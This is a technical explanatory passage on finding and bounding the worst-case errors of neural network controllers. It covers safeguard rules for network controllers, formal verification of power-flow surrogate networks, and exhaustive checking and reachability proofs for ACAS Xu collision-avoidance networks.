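REGUARD also uses the failures to build a safeguard. It compares the controller's decisions with those of the best established method under the same conditions and derives simple rules from the differences. A typical rule for Park classifies a situation as risky if a small job arrives while a slow server has a backlog and a fast server is free. Further rules then allow the job to go to fast servers. If no rule applies, the controller's own decision stands.

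The first set of rules removed 79 to 85 per cent of the losses in the worst conditions and slightly improved performance in ordinary ones. Retraining the controllers on difficult conditions often made them worse in ordinary use. For Sage, the gap on ordinary traffic grew as much as fifteenfold.

Hè and colleagues then searched for failures in the protected controllers and learned a new set of rules from all the failures found so far. Over three rounds, the average loss that the search could find fell from 63.8 to 3.8 per cent for Sage and from 33.5 to 2.4 per cent for Park (the paper gives Park's initial loss as both 33.5 and 43.5 per cent).

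This is a much better result than for Go programs, where repeated searches kept finding serious failures. The task is easier, because the search controls only a few quantities and the rules can fall back on methods that already work. But the remaining 3.8 per cent is only what one kind of search found, and another kind might find more. The result also holds only within the limits the operators set.

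Feasible conditions may still be rare. Sage fell about 40 per cent short of achievable performance even under conditions chosen at random from the permitted range, so its failures are not confined to a small part of that range. But real traffic is not spread evenly over the range. To judge the risk, an operator would have to estimate how often links behave like those in the sequences the search found, and records of ordinary traffic may contain few examples.

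## Proving how large an error can be: networks for power grids

*Verification* proves that a network's error cannot exceed some value, called a *verified bound*, anywhere in a stated domain. The true worst-case error may be well below this bound. A search for failing inputs can show that the worst-case error is at least some value. Power grids suit verification because their safety limits are formulas, which a computer can check at any input without a person labelling examples.

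### Optimal power flow

A grid operator decides how much each generator should produce. Production must match demand, and every generator, power line and voltage must stay within its limits. Finding the cheapest outputs that meet these conditions is called *optimal power flow*. Suppose a city draws power from a cheap generator behind a line that can carry 100 megawatts (MW) and from an expensive generator nearby. If demand is 90 MW, the cheap generator should supply all of it. If demand is 150 MW, the cheap one should supply 100 MW and the expensive one 50 MW.

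If a network's output sets the cheap generator to 110 MW, the generator will overload the line by 10 MW. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and a protective relay may disconnect it. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may also overload, and this cascade can black out a region. Voltages outside their limits can damage equipment or make the grid unstable.

Conventional solvers find these outputs reliably but slowly. Wind and solar power make the state of a grid less predictable, so operators want to solve the problem for thousands of possible conditions in close to real time. A surrogate network takes the demand at each point of the grid and returns the generator outputs almost instantly.

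The full problem, AC optimal power flow, is nonlinear because power depends on products of voltages and currents. Engineers often use a simplified version, DC optimal power flow, which treats voltage magnitudes as constant and makes all the equations linear.

### An exact answer for three units

A three-unit bump like the one in the first section shows how verification works:

$$\phi(x)=h_1-2h_2+h_3,\qquad h_1=\max(0,x+1),\quad h_2=\max(0,x),\quad h_3=\max(0,x-1).$$

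Suppose $x$ is the change in a load, between −2 and 2, and $\phi(x)$ is the resulting overload on a line. Tests at $x=-2,-1,1$ and $2$ all give zero overload.

Each unit is either off, with output zero, or on, with output equal to its input. A binary variable $b$, which must be 0 or 1, can record which. If a unit's input $z$ always lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, four inequalities describe its output $h$ exactly:

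$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,b,\qquad h\le z-l(1-b).$$

When $b=0$, the first and third inequalities force $h=0$, and the second then requires $z\le0$. When $b=1$, the second and fourth force $h=z$, and the first then requires $z\ge0$. Maximising $\phi$ under these inequalities is a *mixed-integer linear program*, a standard type of problem with good commercial solvers.

Three binary variables have eight settings, but only four of them can occur here:

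| Range of $x$ | Units that are on | $\phi(x)$ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | $h_1$ | $x+1$ | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | $h_1$, $h_2$ | $1-x$ | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | all three | 0 | 0 |

The worst overload is 1, at $x=0$, which the four tests missed. The solver also returns the input that causes it, so anyone can confirm the result by running the network on it.

A network with 150 units has about $10^{45}$ settings, far too many to try, so solvers use *branch and bound*. They first let the binary variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve but gives an answer that is too high and serves only as a ceiling. In the example, setting $b_1=b_3=\tfrac12$ at $x=0$ allows $h_1=1.5$ and $h_3=0.5$, which gives a ceiling of 2, although the true outputs are 1 and 0. Solvers then fix one variable at 0 and at 1, compute a new ceiling for each case, and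 continue. They drop any case whose ceiling is no higher than a value the network is already known to reach.

### Enclosing each unit between straight lines

A faster method called CROWN replaces each ReLU by two straight lines, one that is never below it and one that is never above it. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at $l$ and $u$. The lower line is $\alpha z$, with any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For the example network,

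$$h_1\le\tfrac34(x+2),\qquad h_3\le\tfrac14(x+2),\qquad h_2\ge\alpha x,$$

and therefore

$$\phi(x)\le(x+2)-2\alpha x.$$

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its maximum is at one end of the range. Changing $\alpha$ from 0 to $\tfrac12$ lowers the bound from 4 to 2, which is the tightest bound any slope gives. A version called α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient descent.

Splitting the range at $x=0$ removes the remaining slack. For $x\le0$, the units $h_2$ and $h_3$ are off and $h_1\le\tfrac12(x+2)$, so the overload is at most 1. For $x\ge0$, the units $h_1$ and $h_2$ are on and $h_3\le\tfrac12x$, so the overload is at most $1-\tfrac12x$, which never exceeds 1. This proof needs two cases, whereas listing every possible setting took four. β-CROWN applies such splits to large networks and processes many cases at once on graphics processors. Given unlimited time, it always finds either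 a proof or an input that violates the limit.

This network has a test-set maximum of 0, a worst case of 1 and a verified bound of 4, 2 or 1, depending on how much computation the verifier uses. The gap between the verified bound and the worst case tends to grow with depth, because the limits $l$ and $u$ for each layer are computed from the bounds on the layer before.

### Why no method is fast on every network

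*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows why exact verification is NP-hard by building a network from a logical formula. The formula is made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", all of which must be true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each variable, two units produce a signal that is 1 if the variable is true and 0 if it is false, and two more do the same for its negation. Another two units per clause add up the clause's three signals and cap the sum at 1. The output adds up these capped sums, so it equals the number of true clauses.

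Wurm proves that inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the same inputs rounded to 0 or 1. With $m$ clauses, the output can therefore reach $m$ only if some assignment makes the whole formula true. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network of 1,201 units. A verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve every such formula quickly, and therefore every problem in NP. Wurm credits the hardness result to earlier work by Katz and colleagues and by Sälzer and Lange. The result concerns the hardest networks, and trained networks can be much easier to verify.

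Verification is even harder when the weights are uncertain, which can happen because radiation flips bits in an aircraft computer's memory or because an analogue chip stores weights imprecisely. Ordinary verification treats the weights as constants, so a weight times an unknown input is a linear term. If the weight is also unknown, the term is a product of two unknowns. Wurm proves that the problem is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Mathematicians call this class of problems $\exists\mathbb{R}$. It contains NP, and most suspect that it is larger.

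The result holds even for networks without nonlinear units, for which ordinary verification is easy, and even when the tolerance shrinks as a fixed power of the number of weights. Therefore, unless $\exists\mathbb{R}$ equals NP, no mixed-integer linear program of manageable size can cover uncertain weights in general. The proof uses weights that each appear in two places in the network, as weights in image-processing networks often do. Wurm leaves open the cases where each weight appears only once and where only a single weight is faulty.

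Adding random noise to the weights does not make verification easy. Wurm reports that Soltanalian considered networks whose weights all receive a little random noise before verification. No verifier that always gives a correct answer can run in expected polynomial time on such networks, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP.

The power-flow studies below avoid this difficulty by taking the stored weights as exact.

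### Exact worst cases for DC power flow

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) computed what they believe were the first exact worst cases for networks that solve DC optimal power flow. They used seven standard test grids with 9 to 300 *buses*, the points where lines, loads and generators meet. Each load could vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. For each grid, they solved the problem conventionally for 100,000 random load patterns, trained networks with three layers of 50 units on 80,000 of them, and kept the rest for testing.

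The networks' mean error in the generator outputs was below 1 per cent of each generator's range. Venzke and colleagues then wrote the networks as mixed-integer programs to find the largest possible violations of the generator and line limits. The table compares these worst cases with the largest violations at any of the 100,000 load patterns, including those used for training. The figures are in MW and are averages over five trained networks.

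| Grid | Generators: largest in data | Generators: worst case | Lines: largest in data | Lines: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

Across the seven grids, the worst-case violation averaged 6.7 times the largest violation in the data, and reached 32.7 times for the lines of the 118-bus grid. The worst generator violation on that grid was almost a quarter of the grid's total load. The 57-bus result proves that no load pattern in the domain makes the network overload a line, which testing cannot establish.

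The network actually makes these errors, because the solver returns a load pattern that causes each violation. The patterns lay at the boundary of the domain, where some loads are at their minimum or maximum. The worst case probably shifts many loads in the harmful direction at once, as the attack in the previous section did with image pixels.

Venzke and colleagues also measured how far the predicted outputs can be from the optimal ones, which is the worst-case error in the strict sense. This required adding the conditions for an optimal solution to the same program. On the 118-bus grid, the largest error found in the data for any generator's output was 35 per cent of that generator's range, while the worst-case error was 266 per cent. For the 162-bus and 300-bus grids, the solver did not finish within three hours. Computing the worst-case limit violations took only about five minutes per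 network on a laptop.

The results may not be exact, because Venzke and colleagues took a shortcut. If a unit stayed on, or stayed off, for all 100,000 load patterns, they fixed it in that state and removed its binary variable. They did this for 56.5 per cent of the units. But some of these units may switch near the boundary, where the data is thinnest and the worst cases lie. If they do, the program describes the network incorrectly there and could miss a larger violation. The same limitation applies to the 57-bus proof.

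The results also assume that the grid's lines stay the same. If a storm takes out a line, the equations change and the guarantee no longer applies. The DC equations are also an approximation, so a neural network whose outputs meet every limit in the DC model could still violate one on a real grid.

### Training against the verified bound

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, compared two designs on the full AC problem for grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. For each grid they generated 55,000 load patterns, using 40,000 for training, 10,000 for tuning and 5,000 for testing.

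The "power network" predicts the generators' power and voltage settings, and a conventional solver then calculates the state of the rest of the grid. The solver ensures that supply matches demand, but it works by repeated approximation, so CROWN cannot compute bounds through it and can verify only the generator limits.

The "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give all the currents and power flows, so every limit can be verified. On the 793-bus grid, it is about 60,000 times as fast as a conventional solver, compared with 140 times for the power network. But its predicted voltages don't correspond exactly to the actual demand at each bus.

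They trained each design in two ways. Ordinary training penalised errors and limit violations at the training examples. Penalised training added a penalty on CROWN's upper bound on violations across the whole domain. Gradient descent can reduce this bound because it is a formula in the weights. Flat surfaces above and below can enclose the products and magnitudes in the AC equations, just as they enclose ReLUs.

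After training, Giraud and colleagues used the combined method, αβ-CROWN, to search for the smallest bound they could prove. They repeatedly picked a limit in the middle of a range and tried to prove that no violation exceeds it. They lowered the top of the range if they found a proof, and raised the bottom if they found an input whose violation exceeded the limit. They also raised the bottom if the verifier ran out of time, which doesn't show whether any violation exceeds the limit, so only the top of the final range is proven.

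The next table gives the largest violation of the voltage limits for the voltage networks, in "per unit", the ratio to the grid's nominal voltage. Operators normally keep voltages within about 5 to 10 per cent of nominal, so a violation of 0.1 per unit is already serious.

| Grid | Ordinary: test-set maximum | Ordinary: verified bound | Penalised: test-set maximum | Penalised: verified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
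| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Penalised training lowered the bound on every grid, by a factor of about 150 on the largest. It also produced a proof that no load pattern in the domain overloads any line of the 57-bus grid. For the power networks, the bound on generator voltage violations fell to 0.10 per unit or less, and to zero on the 118-bus grid. The bound on generator power violations fell by 44 to 89 per cent in the paper's tables, although its text gives a reduction of at least 55 per cent.

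Accuracy mostly fell only slightly, but some losses were larger. On the 793-bus grid, the average match between predicted and actual demand at individual buses fell from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent for active power, which does useful work, and from 81.7 to 72.0 per cent for reactive power, which supports the voltage. Training the voltage network took 28 hours instead of 20.

The penalty is an average over all the grid's components, so a single component can still have a large violation. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70 per cent of the generator limits had verified violations below 0.5 per cent of the generator's capacity, but one generator's violation reached 10.8 per cent.

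### What a bound of 53 means

For the ordinary 793-bus network, the largest error on the test set was 0.01, and the verified upper bound was 53. The worst case is somewhere between the two, so we can't conclude that testing missed an error 5,000 times as large.

Much of the gap between the test-set maximums and the verified bounds is probably due to loose bounds. The verifier had 300 seconds for the larger grids and often stopped before it had split enough cases to tighten the bounds. The results for generator power also suggest this. For the same network, the test-set maximum was 0.75 per unit and the verified bound was 3,820, which is 29 times the grid's total load at the usual 100 MW per unit. Giraud and colleagues attribute such figures to the time limit and to loose enclosures, and consider it impractical to verify generator limits for networks trained in the ordinary way.

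The power formulas add to the problem because they multiply voltages by properties of the lines, some of which are very large. On one kind of short connection, a voltage error of 0.01 per unit becomes a current error of about 50. The multiplication magnifies real voltage errors as much as it magnifies slack in the voltage bounds.

The tests also cover different load patterns from the bounds. In the test data, the loads tend to rise and fall together, and a given load exceeds 98 per cent of its nominal value in fewer than one pattern in a thousand. The bound covers every combination of loads between 60 and 100 per cent, including those with neighbouring towns at opposite extremes. Some of the real error within the gap may therefore come from conditions that rarely occur.

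The figures don't prove that penalised training reduced the 793-bus network's worst-case error. That error is between 0.05 and 0.35 for the penalised network and between 0.01 and 53 for the ordinary one, and these ranges overlap. CROWN's bound falls when the true worst-case error falls, but also when the network becomes easier to enclose between straight lines, and the penalty encourages both. The largest error on the test set rose from 0.01 to 0.05 with the penalty, which suggests that at least part of the drop in the bound came from the network becoming easier to enclose.

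The tighter bound still helps an operator, because a bound of 0.35 rules out far more than a bound of 53, whatever the true values are. But no grid can run safely with a voltage 0.35 per unit beyond its limit, and Giraud and colleagues accept that the bound might have to fall further before wide use.

A load pattern that produces a violation of, say, 20 would narrow the range by proving that the ordinary network's worst violation is at least that large. Gradient searches like those in the previous section could look for such a pattern, and the verifier returns one whenever it disproves a limit. A longer verifier run with more splits could lower the upper bound. When the largest violation found equals the upper bound, as in the three-unit example and the DC study, the worst case is known exactly.

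### Smaller domains and clamped outputs

If the worst cases lie at the boundary of the domain, training a network on a wide range of loads and using it only on a narrower one can reduce them. Venzke and colleagues tested this by verifying their networks on smaller domains. When they narrowed the range of each load from 60–100 per cent to 68–92 per cent of its maximum, all the worst cases for three of the grids fell to less than 20 per cent of their former values.

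The smaller domain keeps 60 per cent of each load's range, but the 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If they vary independently, the chance that all of them are inside the smaller range is $0.6^{99}$, or about $10^{-22}$. Real loads move together, which raises that chance, but the neural network would still be outside its verified domain whenever a single load left its smaller range. Widening the training range also has a limit. Venzke and colleagues found that above 100 per cent loading, the problem often has no solution to learn from.

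Giraud and colleagues repeated the test with their penalised networks. For the power networks, nearly all the bounds fell close to zero as the domain shrank, and the largest remaining bound was 5 per cent of its original value. For the voltage networks, large bounds persisted even on very small domains, which they attribute to loose enclosures of the nonlinear formulas. Their smallest domain is a single load pattern at 80 per cent of nominal. Running the network once on that pattern gives its actual violation, and comparing this value with the bounds on slightly larger domains would take little computation and give an estimate of how loose the bounds are.

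Violations of generator limits are simpler to fix. If the network assigns 120 MW to a 100 MW generator, the control software can *clamp* the value to 100 MW. Giraud and colleagues therefore worry less about the large bounds on generator power. But clamping leaves 20 MW of demand for other generators to cover. Usually one "slack" generator makes up any difference between supply and demand. In the DC study, the slack generator had the worst violation in 18 of 35 trained networks, and clamping it would leave demand unmet.

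Line flows and most voltages cannot be clamped, because they result from the generators' settings and the laws of physics and no operator sets them directly. A proof about the neural network therefore matters most for these quantities, but among the AC networks, only the voltage network allows one.

### What current tools can handle

The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition shows the size of network that verification tools are now tested on. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered 13 tools and that αβ-CROWN came first. The tools were tested on 3,618 problems in 30 groups, with time limits between 20 seconds and an hour per problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025)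 reports eight teams and 25 groups of problems.

| Problems | Coefficients | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |
| AC optimal power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 |
| aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |

The table lists problems that tools have tried, and some may remain unsolved. The size of the domain matters as much as the size of the network. The largest network classifies photographs, and its problems allow small changes to a single photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. The power-flow problems likewise cover small changes around one load pattern, chosen so that a simple gradient search finds no failure. Most proofs that cover everything a system may encounter are for small networks with few inputs, such as the controllers and the collision-avoidance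 networks. The 793-bus network of Giraud and colleagues is an exception, but its bounds are loose.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but in image classifiers this can greatly reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe some of the best networks trained for provable robustness. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, one of them classifies 57.2 per cent of the unaltered test images correctly and provably withstands every permitted change on 35.5 per cent. The most robust network in the previous section resisted attacks on 75.3 per cent, but without a proof. Even for networks trained in this way, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts reached the limit of 1,000 seconds without a result. These attempts alone took about 35 days of computing.

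A proof is also unreliable if the program that produces it, the verifier, is faulty. Verifiers contain bugs, so the competition includes problems with known answers, some built from logical formulas in the way described above and others with well-hidden failing inputs. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but a computer runs the network with rounded ones, so when an output is close to a limit, the proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs. An engineer can allow for this by proving that the network meets a slightly stricter limit than the grid needs.

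All of these proofs require a specification that a computer can evaluate. Line ratings and voltage limits are easy to write down, but *Science of Safe AI* notes that verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because they usually have no formula. For example, a verifier can prove that small changes to the pixels of one photograph never alter a network's answer, but not that the network recognises every pedestrian. *Science of Safe AI* also identifies scalability as a serious obstacle.

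## Checking every case: networks for aircraft collision avoidance

If the target function is a finite table, engineers can find all of a network's errors by running it on every entry. Aircraft collision avoidance offers such a table. Large airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its successors, the *ACAS X* family, include ACAS Xa, which gives vertical advice to the pilots of large aircraft, and ACAS Xu, which gives turning advice to unmanned aircraft. Both take their advice from precomputed tables. The tables are too large for current aircraft computers, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce them.

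### Advice calculated in advance

The designers model an encounter as a *Markov decision process*. The state $s$ describes the encounter, for example the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds. Once a second, the system chooses an action $a$, such as "turn left". The next state $s'$ is partly random, because the other aircraft may manoeuvre and pilots differ in how sharply they respond. The reward $R(s,a)$ is very negative for a near collision (less than 500 ft apart horizontally and 100 ft vertically) and slightly negative for an alert. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the formula for the score of each action:

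$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Here $T$ is the probability of each next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. The computer starts with every score at zero and applies the formula until the scores settle. In flight, the system gives the advice with the highest score.

The table allows some risk by design. Suppose the system loses 100 points for a near collision and 1 for an alert. If an alert would cut the chance of a near collision from 20 to 10 per cent, the expected scores are −20 without it and −11 with it, so the system alerts. If it would cut the chance from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the expected scores are −1 and −1.5, so the system does not alert.

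The horizontal table for ACAS Xu has seven inputs: the distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), the raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but the remaining 120 million points, with five scores each, still need over 2 GB. A current flight management computer has 512 MB. Newer hardware could easily hold the table, but certifying that hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive.

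### The first networks

Julian and colleagues first compressed the table into a single network of 2.4 MB. With ordinary training on the squared error, the network kept only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turning advisories, because the best two scores in a state are often close together and a small error can reverse their order. They then penalised the network more heavily for scoring the best action too low or any other action too high, which raised the share to between 90 and 94 per cent. Across all grid points, including the many where the right advice is "clear of conflict", the final network disagreed with the table at 2.02 per cent.

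In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had 1.27 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's output changing gradually between grid points, where the table uses the nearest entry. But the network took 50 times as long to compute its advice, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. They had also revised the table by then, and the first set of small networks did worse than the revised table, with 1.85 near collisions per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.47.

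One cause was a jump in the target. To stop alerts from ending too early, the designers had subtracted a penalty from the score for "clear of conflict" wherever the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 ft of each other. This made the score drop by about 15 points at the edge of that region. The networks blurred the edge, and fitting it also made them less accurate elsewhere. Since a simple formula determines the penalty, Julian and colleagues trained the networks without it and subtracted it from their outputs afterwards. This and a further change to the training lowered the rate to 1.45 per 10,000. With ten million simulated encounters, the remaining difference from the table could easily be due to chance.

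### Errors without missing data

The table gives the right answer at every grid point, and developers can train the network on all of them. Any errors at those points must therefore come from the network's limited capacity or from the training algorithm. Overfitting is harmless because the task is to memorise the table. The experiments with student networks were a less clean test of training because the target could have spikes between the samples.

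In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a German Aerospace Center study, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues measured these errors for different designs. They used HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source imitations of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. Julian and Kochenderfer had published these imitations because parts of ACAS X were not public.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | turns (5 advisories) | climbs and descents (9 advisories) |
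| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Final design | 3 hidden layers of 100 units | 5 hidden layers of 100 units |
| Table entries reproduced, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |

The study compared 120 designs and trained each one five times per network. The designs had two to seven hidden layers of 25 to 200 units, used ReLU or one of two other activation functions, and learned either all the scores or only the best advisory. Good designs had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units, learned only the best advisory, and reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries. ReLU worked best. Wider layers barely improved the typical result and made results vary more between training runs. Using more than five hidden layers made the typical result worse.

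An HCAS network with three hidden layers of 200 units has about 82,000 coefficients, more than the number of entries it has to learn, so too little capacity is unlikely to explain all of the errors. Christensen and colleagues also suspect that training gets harder as networks grow.

They do not map the errors, but they suggest that angles cause many of those in HCAS. Bearings of −180 and +180 degrees both mean that the intruder is directly behind, yet the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of the range. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine might help.

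The VCAS results are harder to interpret. In typical training runs, the VCAS networks got a 10 to 100 times smaller share of entries wrong than the HCAS networks, but the final averages in the table show a larger share for VCAS. Both can be true if one or two of the nine VCAS networks made most of the errors. If eight of them were perfect, the ninth would have to get a fifth of its entries wrong to produce the average.

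### Correcting every known error

A *Safety Net* combines a network with a list of its errors:

1. The developers run the trained network on every grid point and compare its advice with the full table.
2. They store each point where the two differ, together with the right advice, in a small lookup table.
3. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point.
4. It searches the lookup table for that point. If the point is there, the system gives the stored advice. Otherwise it runs the network.

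The combined system agrees with the full table at every grid point, however poor the network is. A worse network just needs a longer list. For HCAS, the list contains about 7,500 of the table's 2.2 million entries, and for VCAS, about 814,000 of 36 million. The combined systems take up 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB, so both fit into 512 MB. On a workstation, they produce an output in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

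Christensen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, but they compare these small systems with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs. Julian and Kochenderfer give the size of the open tables, with all their scores, as 40.6 MB for HCAS and 1.22 GB for VCAS, so the Safety Nets are only about nine and six times smaller, respectively. The Safety Nets also store only the best advisory, not the scores. A plain table that does the same with one byte per grid point would take 2.2 MB for HCAS and 36 MB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact list could reduce the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but a plain table could also pack two advisories into each byte. For tables this small, the networks therefore save little or no memory.

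A system that stores only the best advisory, without the scores, also cannot handle several intruders or uncertain sensor readings the way ACAS X does. ACAS X adds up or compares the scores for each intruder to choose one advisory for all of them, and it averages scores over several possible states when those readings are uncertain.

Christensen and colleagues summarise an earlier Safety Net, built by Damour and colleagues in 2021. It divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes. For each box, verification tools of the kind used for power grids determined which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it. If these did not match the table, or the tools could not decide, the box went into the lookup table. The two best designs agreed with the table at rates of 95.4 and 95.8 per cent. These rates are lower than the 99.65 per cent for HCAS, but the test was stricter because it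 covered whole boxes, and a network can be right at a grid point and wrong a short distance away. However, the test covered only aircraft at the same altitude, each flying at one fixed speed. The networks were also much larger, at 122 and 218 MB.

### Ten properties of single advisories

Engineers can prove that a network's advice is sensible in particular situations without comparing the network with the whole table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented one of the first tools for this and applied it to the 45 small ACAS Xu networks. Like the solvers in the previous section, the tool splits a problem into cases with a ReLU on or off, but it delays each split until it seems necessary. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties.

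| Property | Networks tested | Held | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Clear of conflict" scores well if a slow intruder is far away | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advice in that situation | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. The network alerts if an intruder straight ahead is approaching | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. It alerts if a slower intruder straight ahead is moving away | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
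| 5. It advises "strong right" if a nearby intruder approaches from the left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. It advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. It never advises a strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. After "weak left", with large vertical separation, it advises only that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9. It advises "strong left" for a certain nearby intruder, even after "weak right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
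| 10. It advises "clear of conflict" for a certain distant intruder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The violation of property 8 was a real error, because the network disagreed with the table on that input. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable, and the fault lay in the specification. The networks are meant to favour the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues warn that their tool uses rounded arithmetic, so its proofs are not strictly guaranteed to be correct.

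Proving such properties does little to show whether the networks prevent collisions. In property 3, the intruder is at most 1,800 ft ahead and the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 ft per second. They will meet in less than a second, and in that time the strongest turn moves the aircraft about 20 ft sideways. All 42 networks passed, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, no advice could prevent a near collision. Property 3 does not test whether the networks ever let aircraft get into that position, which is the important question.

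### From single advisories to whole encounters

Collision avoidance is a *closed loop*, in which the advice changes the aircraft's path and so changes the inputs a second later. A wrong advisory therefore need not cause a collision. If the system advises "weak left" instead of "strong left" 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, it has about 40 more chances to correct the course. If a network gave wrong advice 2 per cent of the time, independently each second, about 70 per cent of one-minute encounters would include at least one wrong advisory. The first network of Julian and colleagues was wrong at about 2 per cent of grid points, yet only about one simulated encounter in 8,000 ended in a near collision.

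But a closed loop can also make a small error dangerous. A network may be wrong in only a few states, but if its correct advice elsewhere leads many aircraft into those states, the share of wrong entries greatly understates the risk. Advice that alternates between left and right can use up the time available to avoid a collision without moving the aircraft away from the other one.

Julian and Kochenderfer analysed whole encounters for HCAS and VCAS. They divided the possible states into small cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory the networks could give anywhere in each cell. They worked out which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, given limits on how they move. They started from every cell where an encounter can begin and repeated this step until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If the set never included a near collision, the system is safe under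 the assumed limits.

For VCAS, the proof succeeded even though the networks disagreed with the table at 5.1 per cent of grid points. It assumed that the intruder flies level and that the pilot responds at once, with an acceleration within 5 ft/s² of the expected value. At that limit, the smallest guaranteed vertical separation at the critical moment was 101 ft, just above the 100 ft that counts as a near collision. With a tolerance of 6 ft/s², the proof failed. It also failed if the pilot could take three seconds to respond, because the system kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction. A rule against reversing its advice more than once fixed this.

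For HCAS, the researchers trained networks on different coordinates to make the analysis easier. The proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 ft if the aircraft flies at 200 ft per second and the intruder flies in a straight line at 185 ft per second. The proof failed when they allowed even slightly different turn rates, but succeeded after they retrained the networks to alert more readily. They could not prove safety with 5 per cent errors in the measured position, or with an intruder as fast as the aircraft. A failed proof doesn't mean that a collision is possible, because the method overestimates the range of positions the aircraft can reach.

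### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined the 45 early ACAS Xu networks over the full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards second by second from every possible near collision, keeping only earlier states from which the networks' advice led towards that collision. They rounded the inputs to keep the number of states manageable. If a path led back to the start of an encounter, they replayed it with the original networks without rounding.

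They usually found real failures in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the way of an intruder approaching from behind when the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision, just as the bearing wrapped around from −180 to +180 degrees. That fits Christensen and colleagues' suspicion about angles, although these are different networks.

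Many failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounded inputs is safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft per second. They found another failure of the original networks just below that range, at 964 ft per second. The system with rounded inputs was also safe at the two speeds used for HCAS, so their results do not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof.

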